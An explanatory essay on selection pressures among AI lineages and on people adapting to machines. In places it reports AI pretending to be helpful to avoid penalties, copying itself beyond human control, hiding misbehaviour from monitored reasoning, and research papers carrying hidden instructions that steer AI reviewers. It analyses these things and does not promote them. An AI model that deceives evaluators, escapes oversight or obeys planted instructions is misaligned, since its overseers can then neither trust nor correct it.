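In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage, such as a company's family of chatbots, and usually share software and infrastructure. A lineage grows when the money or attention its instances earn leads to more instances in the next cycle of training and release.

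In each cycle, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more copies or spends a fraction, c, on a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", a term that describes only the instance's behaviour, not its goals. The share of a lineage's instances that help people, f, passes from one cycle to the next.

In normal cycles, helping people reduces the number of copies an instance leaves by a fraction c. If c is 0.1, helpful instances leave 90 copies for every 100 that unhelpful ones leave. But each cycle has a probability p of a failure that hits every instance at once, perhaps because of a fault in shared software or a power shortage. People then choose which instances to restore, and having helped them can improve an instance's chance of being chosen.

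Suppose that p is 0.02, people restore every helpful instance and no others, and machines can't restore themselves. Three lineages start at the same size and go through 100 cycles, two of which bring a failure:

- The first never helps anyone. It grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out.
- The second always helps. It comes through both failures whole but carries 10% fewer instances forward in each of the 98 normal cycles.
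- In the third, 20% of instances help. It loses 80% of its instances in each failure but gives up only 2% in each normal cycle.

The third lineage ends up about 170 times as large as the second. Helping works like insurance, and a lineage can do too much or too little of it.

Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. In this simple case, the part that depends on f is:

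p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

The first term covers the instances that survive a failure, and the second covers what remains in a normal cycle after subtracting what the lineage gives up by helping. The total is highest when f = p/c, which here is 0.02/0.1, or 20%.

### Why shared benefits don't favour helpful machines

Helpful machines might also benefit themselves indirectly. If they improved public health, for example, healthier people might build more data centres. But if every machine lineage can use the data centres, the helpful one gains nothing over its rivals.

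If the extra data centres let every lineage carry 5% more instances into the next cycle, a lineage that always helps multiplies its normal growth by 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, while one that never helps multiplies it by 1.05. The helpful lineage still loses 10% relative to its rival in every cycle. If the two started equal, the helpful one would be about 0.5% of its rival's size after 50 cycles.

The same happens if people restore every instance after a failure, or choose which to restore at random. Helping then uses resources without bringing extra support, so selection favours lineages that never help. People could therefore go on supporting machines that depend on them entirely but do nothing for them.

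### How accurately people must choose

Targeting accuracy is how reliably people direct their support to machines that benefit them and withhold it from those that don't. Lo and Zhao represent it by s, the chance that people restore a helpful instance. They assume that people restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so an s of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. If people do better than that, and offer restoration but no rewards in normal cycles, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

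f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The symbols mean:

- f: the share of a lineage's instances that help people
- p: the probability of a shared failure in each cycle
- c: the fraction of its resources that an instance spends on helping
- s: targeting accuracy
- r: 2s − 1, the gap between a helpful instance's chance of restoration and an unhelpful one's
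- hA: the number of copies that each instance leaves after a failure through the machines' own repairs
- hH: the number of further copies that an instance leaves if people restore it

The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts for unhelpful instances that people restore by mistake, since those get the insurance free. The third subtracts for self-restoration, which makes human help less valuable. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, the formula gives:

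| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, as a share of human capacity | Calculation | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.20 − 0.1225 | about 8% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.20 − 0.1225 − 0.0613 | about 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.20 − 0.1225 − 0.1225 | none |

People who judge correctly nine times out of ten get less than half the helpful behaviour that perfect judges get. Below about 86% accuracy, they get none, even from machines that can't restore themselves. Even with perfect judgement, helping disappears once machines' self-restoration reaches about 20% of human capacity. At 90% accuracy, it disappears at about 6%.

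People could also reward machines in normal cycles, for instance with money, data or hardware. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what an unhelpful instance normally earns. If rB is at least c, the expected reward covers the cost of helping, and selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. At 90% accuracy, B in this example would have to be at least 12.5%. Rewards work however rare failures are, and even if machines can restore themselves, as long as people can still offer something that makes a lineage grow.

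### Machines that need less help

Companies might give their systems backup power, spare servers and software that repairs itself. In the model, whether selection favours helping people then depends on how much a lineage gets from it compared with spending on self-repair. In the example with 90% accuracy, spending 1% of earnings on help buys extra restoration worth 8% of human capacity. Once the same spending on self-repair buys more than that, selection favours self-repair alone, and helping drops abruptly to zero.

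Machines can also stop helping people without any advance in technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, a growing number of machines must share it. Each machine then has less to gain from human help, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions, helping eventually disappears for good if the machine population can keep growing without people.

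A software patch would avoid this shortage, since it can repair a million copies as easily as one, but it would repair the unhelpful copies along with the helpful ones. People would have to choose which lineages to repair instead of which individual copies, for example by repairing the models of companies whose products had mostly benefited them. The insurance mechanism could still work if lineages that behaved helpfully more often received more support.

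### Who would do the checking?

Telling helpful machines from unhelpful ones takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from the result, each person does best by letting others do the checking. Lo and Zhao therefore treat targeting as a public good, like a lighthouse that guides ships whether or not their owners paid for it.

Their model has two types of people. Careful people put effort into judging machines, and the rest support machines at random. In our example, selection favours any helpful behaviour only if accuracy across the population exceeds about 86%. If careful people are right 90% of the time, about 89% of the population must be careful to reach that threshold. Even if careful people never made a mistake, about 71% would have to be careful.

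If people who check machines carefully keep some of the benefit for themselves, the habit can sustain itself, but only once enough people have it. More checking produces more helpful machines, which makes checking more worthwhile. Less checking can likewise lead to less help, which makes checking less worthwhile. If the benefits are entirely shared, selection eliminates careful people even when they start as a large majority.

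Lo and Zhao assume that people inherit their habits and that careful people die out because they have fewer children. In practice, people could stop checking within months because they are busy. They could also form institutions that check for everyone and share the burden, so the free-rider problem is real but easier to escape than in the model.

People might lose the ability to restrain machines as well as the motive. An appendix to the paper treats the ability to manage without AI as another kind of insurance, which is a burden in every generation and helps only when AI fails. As failures become rarer, selection favours people who rely on AI more. Very reliable machines could therefore leave people less able to control them.

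### Would some help be enough?

Selection could favour some helpful behaviour but too little to keep people going. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows by itself, that helpful machines speed up its growth and unhelpful ones slow it down, and that both effects strengthen as machines become more numerous relative to people. If nothing limits those effects, the helpful share must exceed:

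harm / (benefit + harm)

Here, benefit and harm are the effects on human growth of equal amounts of helpful and unhelpful machine activity. If they are the same size, more than half of machine activity must be helpful for machines to go on benefiting humans. The 20% that perfect targeting achieved in our example would be enough only if the benefit were more than four times the harm.

If the helpful share stays below the required level, and machines can outgrow people without human support, the human population eventually falls towards zero. Machines that can't restore themselves are less dangerous, because a shrinking human population can restore fewer of them. Each failure then reduces the machine population more, which gives people a chance to recover. This supports a weak version of Butler's hope, in which machines' complete dependence on people can protect people from extinction but doesn't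 stop machines from harming them.

Luck can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran a simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only when failures occurred. Human capacity to restore machines grew with the human population, so both populations' early growth mattered. Helpful behaviour reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. In one successful run, five early failures slowed the machines' growth while the human population grew, whereas in an unsuccessful run, a single early failure let machines pull ahead.

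Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of parameters with no self-restoration and no rewards. Selection favoured enough helpful behaviour in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% of normal earnings raised this to 36.4%. Nobody knows the real parameter values, and Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. But the increase suggests that occasional rescue is a much weaker incentive than regular rewards.

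### Penalties and pretence

People now have more direct ways to influence machines than rescuing them after failures, such as refusing to deploy a model or denying it computing power. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty, where an instance loses part of its next generation if people judge it unhelpful. In the model, people misjudge instances 10% of the time.

Lineages can respond in four ways. Some remain unhelpful and risk the penalty. Some help, at a cost of 10% of their growth. Others pay 15% to appear helpful, or 20% to copy themselves outside human control. The table gives each type's growth, where 1 is the growth of an unhelpful lineage that faces no penalty:

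| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

When the penalty is weak, unhelpful lineages grow fastest. Helpful ones grow fastest when it is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, lineages that pretend to be helpful grow fastest, because people sometimes punish helpful machines by mistake but never punish a successful pretender.

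This result depends on the error rate and on how much pretending reduces growth. No penalty would be too strong if people made mistakes only 5% of the time, or if pretending reduced growth by at least 19% instead of 15%. The model also favours pretenders by assuming that they always succeed. The result is therefore a good reason to improve evaluation before making penalties harsher, but not a general argument against harsh penalties.

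Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving, but their reasoning no longer showed it. This happened during training rather than through competition between lineages, but in both cases the penalty applied only to what evaluators could see.

The effects of control may also not last. Suppose that fully helpful machines leave 5% fewer copies per generation than unhelpful ones, that people stop penalising unhelpful machines, and that they restore machines at random after failures. Over 50 machine generations, roughly one human generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful machines would fall to about 8% of its starting value. Helpful machines could still be the majority by then if unhelpful ones were extremely rare at the start.

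The decline is slower if people keep choosing with some accuracy. In three simulated cases of this kind, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, but selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour in the first few decades after people gave up control would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

### What the model leaves out

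The model assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so some can help while others concentrate on growth. But copies of a real AI model often behave alike. When Lo and Zhao make all instances of a lineage act together, the insurance mechanism leads either all of them to help or none. In our example without self-restoration, selection then favours helping only if people target with about 99.4% accuracy. The 8% of helpful behaviour that people got at 90% accuracy disappears.

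The model also treats a lineage's behaviour as fixed, whereas developers can correct faults by retraining. They may refuse to release a harmful machine that would sell well, or release it for the sales. The model leaves out these decisions, although they currently determine which machines exist.

The machines don't plan either. A more capable system might work out what people reward, help only when someone is watching, or try to influence the institutions that judge it. Including lineages that only pretend to help captures some of the consequences of such planning, but these lineages can't change tactics when people improve their tests.

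The treatment of human welfare is equally simple, because machines count as benefiting people only if they increase the growth of the human population. By this measure, a medicine that made people healthier and happier but led them to have fewer children would be harmful, though people might reasonably disagree.

Many of the numbers are also unknown. We have no record from which to estimate how often a failure would destroy every instance that nobody restored. The value of p/c also depends on how long a machine generation lasts, so the 20% in our example is not a forecast. The model's main use is to show which conditions matter and how they interact.

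### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. He expects AI to show the variation, inheritance and unequal success that selection requires, because companies will use many kinds of AI, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. For example, a company that tells its AI never to break the law may lose business to one that tells its AI not to get caught. People are also less likely to switch off an AI if their daily work depends on it. An AI can even spread by appearing useful without being so, because people reward answers they believe are right.

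Hendrycks thinks machines could help people in return for help while people have something to offer, but not once machines become far more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. In Lo and Zhao's model, this exchange can break down much earlier. In our example with 90% accuracy and no rewards, it ends when machines can do about 6% of the restoration that people do. But selection in the model can also favour helpful machines if people reward them enough and judge them accurately, so competition alone doesn't determine whether AI will be selfish.

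Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that Hendrycks's three conditions also cover dog breeding, which has produced many gentle, obedient dogs. They consider AI systems domesticated too, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They agree that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral" and began to copy itself without human supervision. They also stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people breed fighting dogs and could build lethal weapons.

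According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to this comparison because farmers select animals for traits such as milk production, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so this is weak evidence about systems that can spend money or write software.

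The critics also argue that an app company may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry answers that this is still humans breeding machines, with profit as the aim, and compares it to the design of addictive cigarettes. He may be right about who is responsible, but cigarettes make smokers ill even though humans control their design. Human control over which machines spread protects people only if those in control select for what benefits people. In Lo and Zhao's terms, rewarding a machine for holding people's attention is often poor targeting.

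### From machines to culture

Lo and Zhao count computing power and people rather than songs or beliefs, but their point about shared benefits applies most directly to culture. An accurate article about vaccines might protect thousands of people who never read it, but that protection gives its publisher no advantage over a rival who makes things up. The accurate publisher gains an advantage only if readers reward accuracy itself.

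Suppose that checking facts costs a publisher 10% of its earnings. If readers can tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones 75% of the time, r is 0.5, so the reward for an article they judge accurate must be at least 20% of normal earnings for checking to be worthwhile. If they are right only 55% of the time, r is 0.1 and the reward must be at least 100% of normal earnings.

This complicates the dependence argument, which holds that culture has done limited harm because it needs human hosts. Machine culture's need for an audience protects people only weakly if they can't tell what is good for them, since they could go on paying for variants that harm them.

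The insurance mechanism fits culture less well, because songs and beliefs don't usually all fail at once and then need people to restore them. If a music site shut down, fans might upload their favourite songs elsewhere, but the songs they loved might not be the ones that had benefited them. One devoted fan could also be enough to save a song, since a single file can be copied a million times, whereas the machines in the model need people to restore many instances.

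Cultural variants also move easily between lineages. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent. A way of answering questions, whether considerate or manipulative, could begin in one family of chatbots, spread to others, and survive after the first disappeared, so the success of a lineage is a poor guide to the success of its habits.

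The threshold for human survival has no clear counterpart in culture. The human population could grow for centuries while machines took over making and choosing its songs, or shrink while people kept full control of them. In Lo and Zhao's model, people influence machines only by restoring, rewarding or penalising them. They never write songs that machines learn from, so we can't use the model to estimate how much people would still contribute to a culture that went on benefiting them.

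## What adapting humans to machines would mean in practice

People also adapt to machines, a process that Lo and Zhao's model mostly leaves out. A doctor gets used to a program that highlights polyps, a job applicant rewrites her letter for the software that will read it, and a funding agency limits how many proposals a scientist can send. Some of these changes make people more capable, but others make them serve a machine's requirements at the expense of what they wanted from it.

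### Licklider's partnership and Winner's warning

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described the ideal of cooperation between people and computers. He compared it to the relationship between the fig tree, which can't reproduce without a certain insect, and that insect, which can't eat without the tree. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

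Licklider kept a record of his working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into a common form. He admitted that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical labour was manageable. He had already adapted his aims to his tools, and he hoped a computer would free him from doing so.

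He contrasted this partnership with "humanly extended machines", which engineers had meant to be fully automatic. Some tasks proved too hard to automate, so people stayed on to do them, "more to help than to be helped".

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces two traditions back to this period. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague, whereas the engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted tools that extend what a person can do. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now defends the second view, arguing that designers should stop describing AI as a teammate and build powerful tools that people control. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider left goal-setting to people, "at least in the early years". He also saw the partnership as temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or 500, because he expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking.

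In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described how a partnership between humans and machines can go wrong through reverse adaptation, which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the fashion for speed-reading. People who judge reading by words per minute lose sight of what slow reading is good for, such as stopping to think.

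Reverse adaptation means changing one's goals to suit a machine, so learning to use one doesn't count in itself. A typist trains her fingers to suit the keyboard but still writes the letter she meant to write. It would be reverse adaptation if she came to want only the letters that were easy to type. Winner accepted that technology depends on people who desire, think and decide at every step, but he worried that it had shaped what they desired.

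Technology can also change people's goals for the better. Someone who looks through a telescope may start to care about galaxies, and nobody would say the telescope had harmed her. Winner's idea therefore needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

Changes in skill are the most studied kind of adaptation. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of an existing skill through disuse. Each decision to let a machine do the work may be reasonable, but together these decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill. In principle, the remedy is simply to start practising again.

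The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the program was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction and the three months after.

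The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely on the program too much.

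The doctors were also much busier in the second period. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who do 74% more examinations may look less carefully at each one. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether this happened.

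Doctors also found adenomas less often in examinations with AI (25.3%) than they had before AI was introduced (28.4%). If the program helps, something else seems to have lowered detection in those months. That could be deskilling, haste or a different mix of patients.

Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) add that two other measures didn't fall significantly. One was the average number of adenomas per examination. It dropped by about a fifth, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The other was the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients, and it hardly changed.

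A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

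| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after it was taken away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days.

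By a rough calculation from its confidence interval, the trial can't rule out a lasting drop of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. They also gained nothing from the program while they had it, and some may have ignored it and so never come to rely on it. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

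*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Experienced doctors may lose some skill within months of starting to use AI, but can probably regain it. The loss would harm patients mainly when the program failed or a hospital didn't have it.

### Students who let AI do the exercises

Unlike a doctor who has lost a skill and can practise it again, a student who never learned it has nothing to restore. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how much a few minutes of help affects learning. In their second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

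People who had been given the chatbot solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. The gap was larger in an earlier version of the experiment (57% against 74%), but that version probably screened out more weak participants from the group without AI.

How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who didn't use it solved 89%. But people chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have avoided asking for answers.

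Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people who asked for answers had missed the practice the others got, and some may have resented losing their helper. The experiment therefore shows how a loss of skill could begin, but not that it would last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about this research as a whole, including a trial in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. It also cites a study that found no loss of skill after assistance ended.

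Longer-term evidence is more worrying. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students aged roughly 12 to 18 for 30 months. Students took up AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in results between those who had started and those who hadn't. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24% respectively, and the full drop took about two years to appear.

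Most of the loss occurred among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing their homework for them. According to Strömberg and colleagues, students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

This method controls for differences between students that stay constant, such as family income. It can't control for a change that coincides with AI use, such as a teenager losing interest in school and turning to AI as a result. The Decoder also notes that students reported their own AI use. But the link with homework time makes pure coincidence less likely, and the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* treats the result as a warning that unsupervised use could outweigh the gains from carefully designed tutoring programs.

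This harms students, but they and their teachers don't notice until the exam because homework marks improve. The harm is also hard to undo, since a 19-year-old can't easily repeat two years of school.

### Writing for machine readers

People can change how they express themselves much faster than they can change their skills, because anyone can reword a sentence as soon as they learn what a machine rewards. They may even adapt to criteria the machine doesn't use. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse ran 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. An employer who uses AI to screen applicants may therefore get a distorted picture of all of them, even if the software is fair.

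Some authors write text meant only for machines. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, that told AI systems to give a favourable review. The authors expected reviewers to have a chatbot read the papers for them, and the instructions could only work if they did.

It is harder to show that recommenders have changed an art form. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin reported in 2018 that the introductions of American hit songs had shrunk from more than 20 seconds in 1986 to about 5 seconds in 2015. Streaming services generally pay for a song only once someone has listened for 30 seconds, which gives musicians a reason to start singing sooner. But streaming was uncommon for most of those years, so radio and impatient listeners probably caused much of the change.

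A writer can quickly return to her old style if she still has one. The burden falls mainly on people who don't know what the machine scores highly, or whose natural way of writing is furthest from it. Winner would also ask whether their aims have changed. An applicant who adds keywords she doesn't take seriously has changed only her prose, but her aims have changed if she comes to think that a good letter is one that scores well.

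### Institutions at machine speed

Suppose a funding agency receives 1,000 proposals a year and each reviewer can read ten, so it needs 100 reviewers. If AI lets scientists submit three times as many proposals, the agency can find 200 more reviewers, give each proposal a third as much attention, let machines do the first reading, or limit how many proposals scientists can submit.

In 2025, the United States National Institutes of Health limited each scientist to six grant applications a year after noticing that some were sending very large numbers, in one case more than 40 in a single round, possibly with the help of AI. The limit protects human reviewers and doesn't affect most scientists, since few ever sent more than six. If the agency had instead used machines to read applications first, scientists would have had to write for the machines.

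Courts have mostly required people who use AI to adapt to existing court rules. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, under the existing rule that lawyers are responsible for what they file.

Schools were already adapting to machines in the 1970s. Winner described how American high-school students spent much of their time practising for multiple-choice tests that a computer could mark. Teachers worried that writing skills were declining because the tests didn't measure them. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers saying that schools wouldn't value writing unless the test included it. Schools taught what the computer could mark, which excluded writing, though nobody had decided that writing was unimportant.

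Licklider had hoped that machines would adapt to people instead. He thought computers were too fast and too expensive to work with only one person, so he proposed that each machine divide its time among many users. Each user could then think at a human pace without leaving the machine idle.

Institutions usually take years to change, and changing back can be harder. Winner pointed out that parts of a large system come to depend on one another. If a court dismissed its clerks because software sorted the cases, it would need to recruit and train new ones before it could stop using the software. Lawyers who had built their own systems around the court's might also oppose going back.

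There is also a reasonable case for letting institutions adapt. Tong reviews evidence that people working with AI tend to make worse decisions than AI alone, though they do better at creating content. If that holds for a particular decision, keeping a person in charge of it would lead to worse results for the people it affects.

### Implants and genes

Brain implants are still rare. Elon Musk's company Neuralink reported 12 users in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. Other companies and universities have implanted similar devices in dozens of people. These devices read brain signals so that paralysed people can move a cursor or produce words. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, are far more common, with more than a million fitted.

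The fastest speech implants are impressive compared with what their users could do before. In 2023, Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used one to produce 62 words a minute, though about a quarter of the words were wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported a system that got 97.5% of words right at about 32 words a minute.

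Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person who swapped her voice for either implant would communicate at a fifth to two-fifths of her normal speed. Musk has said that the long-term aim is a kind of symbiosis with AI, but present devices restore communication lost to illness and don't make it faster than healthy speech.

A faster link between brain and computer might not bring people much closer to merging with machines either. A chatbot can already produce text faster than anyone can read it, and people read slowly because they need time to understand. An implant would have to speed up understanding, which no device has done.

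Surgery to remove an implant carries risks, and the user depends on the manufacturer for support. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, which left more than 350 people with no reliable way to get them repaired.

Genetic enhancement would be even slower, because genes spread through a population far too slowly to keep up with machines. Parents could act sooner by choosing among embryos, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the most promising of ten would raise the child's expected IQ by only about 2.5 points. Gene editing might one day do more. Either way, the child would live with an irreversible choice that the parents had based on the machines of their own day.

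### What happens to a translator

Translators have been adapting to machines for longer than people in most other professions. Many now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft. This takes different skills from translating from scratch, because a post-editor has to notice when a fluent sentence is wrong.

An experienced translator could probably go back to translating from scratch with some practice, as the Norwegian doctors went back to working without AI. Beginners are at greater risk because they used to learn on simple jobs such as manuals and brochures, the jobs clients most readily give to machines. A profession could keep its experts for 20 years without producing anyone to replace them.

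Post-editing also changes the translator's prose. Antonio Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) compared post-edited translations with ones people had made from scratch, and found that the post-edited ones used simpler language and stayed closer to the patterns of the original. In the 1990s, the machinery maker Caterpillar had its technical writers use a restricted form of English, partly so that a computer could translate its manuals. This was sensible for tractor manuals, where style matters little, but would be a poor choice for a novel.

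Institutions decide how far a translator can refuse to adapt to machine translation. When agencies sell post-editing (correcting a machine's translation) as the standard service, they pay less per word for it, and a translator who insists on working from scratch may find no clients. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to respond, so these figures may be too high for translators in general.

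Rules can also limit the pressure. Under a 2024 American regulation, hospitals and other health providers that use machine translation for critical text must have a qualified human translator review the translation. That keeps translators employed, but as reviewers. Their role would be close to that of the people in Licklider's "humanly extended machines", who do what engineers couldn't automate.

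### Writing, clocks and machines that keep changing

Many people would call all this ordinary. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king was partly right, since few people now memorise long poems, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back.

Clocks changed institutions as well as habits. Before the railways, Bristol kept its own time, about ten minutes behind London. Railway timetables made local time inconvenient, so towns gradually adopted London time, and in 1880 Parliament made it the legal time throughout Great Britain. People changed when they got up and ate lunch to suit a network of machines, and got a useful railway in return. Research on skills also gives some support to the view that people can benefit from adapting to machines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body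 of pooled evidence from earlier technologies weighs against the fear of deskilling.

The strongest reply is that writing and clocks stayed much the same once people had learned them. A child who learns to tell the time at six can still do it at eighty. Suppose that someone needs L months to learn to work well with a machine, and that the machine changes enough to make this learning useless every T months. The share of the time in which she knows what she is doing is:

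1 − L/T

If a person needs six months to learn a machine that lasts 40 years, she is competent with it almost 99% of the time. If the machine changes every year, she is competent half the time, and if it changes every six months, she never is. With changes that frequent, she would do all of the adapting and get little of the benefit.

The formula exaggerates the problem when some of her learning carries over from one machine to the next, as it usually does. Machines have also adapted to people in one important way. Licklider worried about the gap between human and computer languages, and for decades people closed it by learning commands and codes, but chatbots now respond to ordinary speech.

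Knowledge of where a machine fails goes out of date quickly, because each new version can fail in new places. Writing never posed this problem, since alphabets change slowly. A translator might learn that one system mishandles jokes and legal terms, and check those carefully. The next version may get the jokes right but start dropping negatives. Her old checks would then give her false confidence, and she might not discover the missing negatives until a client complained.

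### Chosen and pressured adaptation

To distinguish willing adaptation from adaptation under pressure, it helps to ask what a person would lose by refusing alone, and whether people would want to refuse if they could all do so together. Asking whether they agreed to adapt isn't enough, because someone who adapts to keep her job also agrees.

A paralysed woman who gets a speech implant chooses to adapt, because she could refuse it without losing anything she has and wants it whatever others do. A town that refused railway time would have suffered, so its people were under pressure to adopt it. But they had reason to accept it, and probably would not have wanted the whole country to go back to local times. The pressure should worry us when a job applicant rewrites her letter for screening software. She loses interviews if she refuses, yet she and her rivals might all be glad to stop, because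 rewriting gives none of them an advantage once everyone does it.

Researchers could ask people the second question directly. Moorkens and colleagues came close in 2018 by having six professional translators translate passages of a novel, some from scratch and some from machine drafts. The translators worked faster with the better drafts, but all six preferred to start from scratch. Six people are too few to represent a profession, and literary translators may value freedom more than most. An agency could learn more by offering its translators the same hourly pay for either method and seeing which they chose.

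The students in Strömberg's study are a harder case. Most of them could have refused AI without penalty and still chose it, so by these questions they adapted freely. But when they chose, they could see that their homework took less time and couldn't yet see their exam results. It would be fairer to ask them again after the exam, and also to ask people who had done their own homework, because someone who has only worked with the machine can't say much about working without it.

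## Ways to keep human influence over machine-made culture

People can also make machines do more of the adapting. Governments, companies and unions have tried this by supporting human makers, telling audiences where works come from, and changing which works get attention. These measures act on what researchers of cultural evolution call variation, transmission and selection. Some have been in use long enough that we can see how they fail.

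### Keeping people among the makers

From 2022, Ireland's government paid 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. It picked them at random from eligible applicants so that researchers could compare them with applicants who had missed out. The recipients spent more time on their art, but the payments don't give them an audience. An analysis for the government put the benefits at €1.39 for every euro spent, though gains in the artists' own wellbeing made up most of that.

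Copyright law makes machine-made works harder to own. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of the result, though people can own the parts they write or arrange themselves. In 2023, for example, the office protected the text and layout of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its pictures, which came from an image generator. Also in 2023, however, the Beijing Internet Court let a man claim copyright in a machine-made picture because he had shaped it through his prompts and settings.

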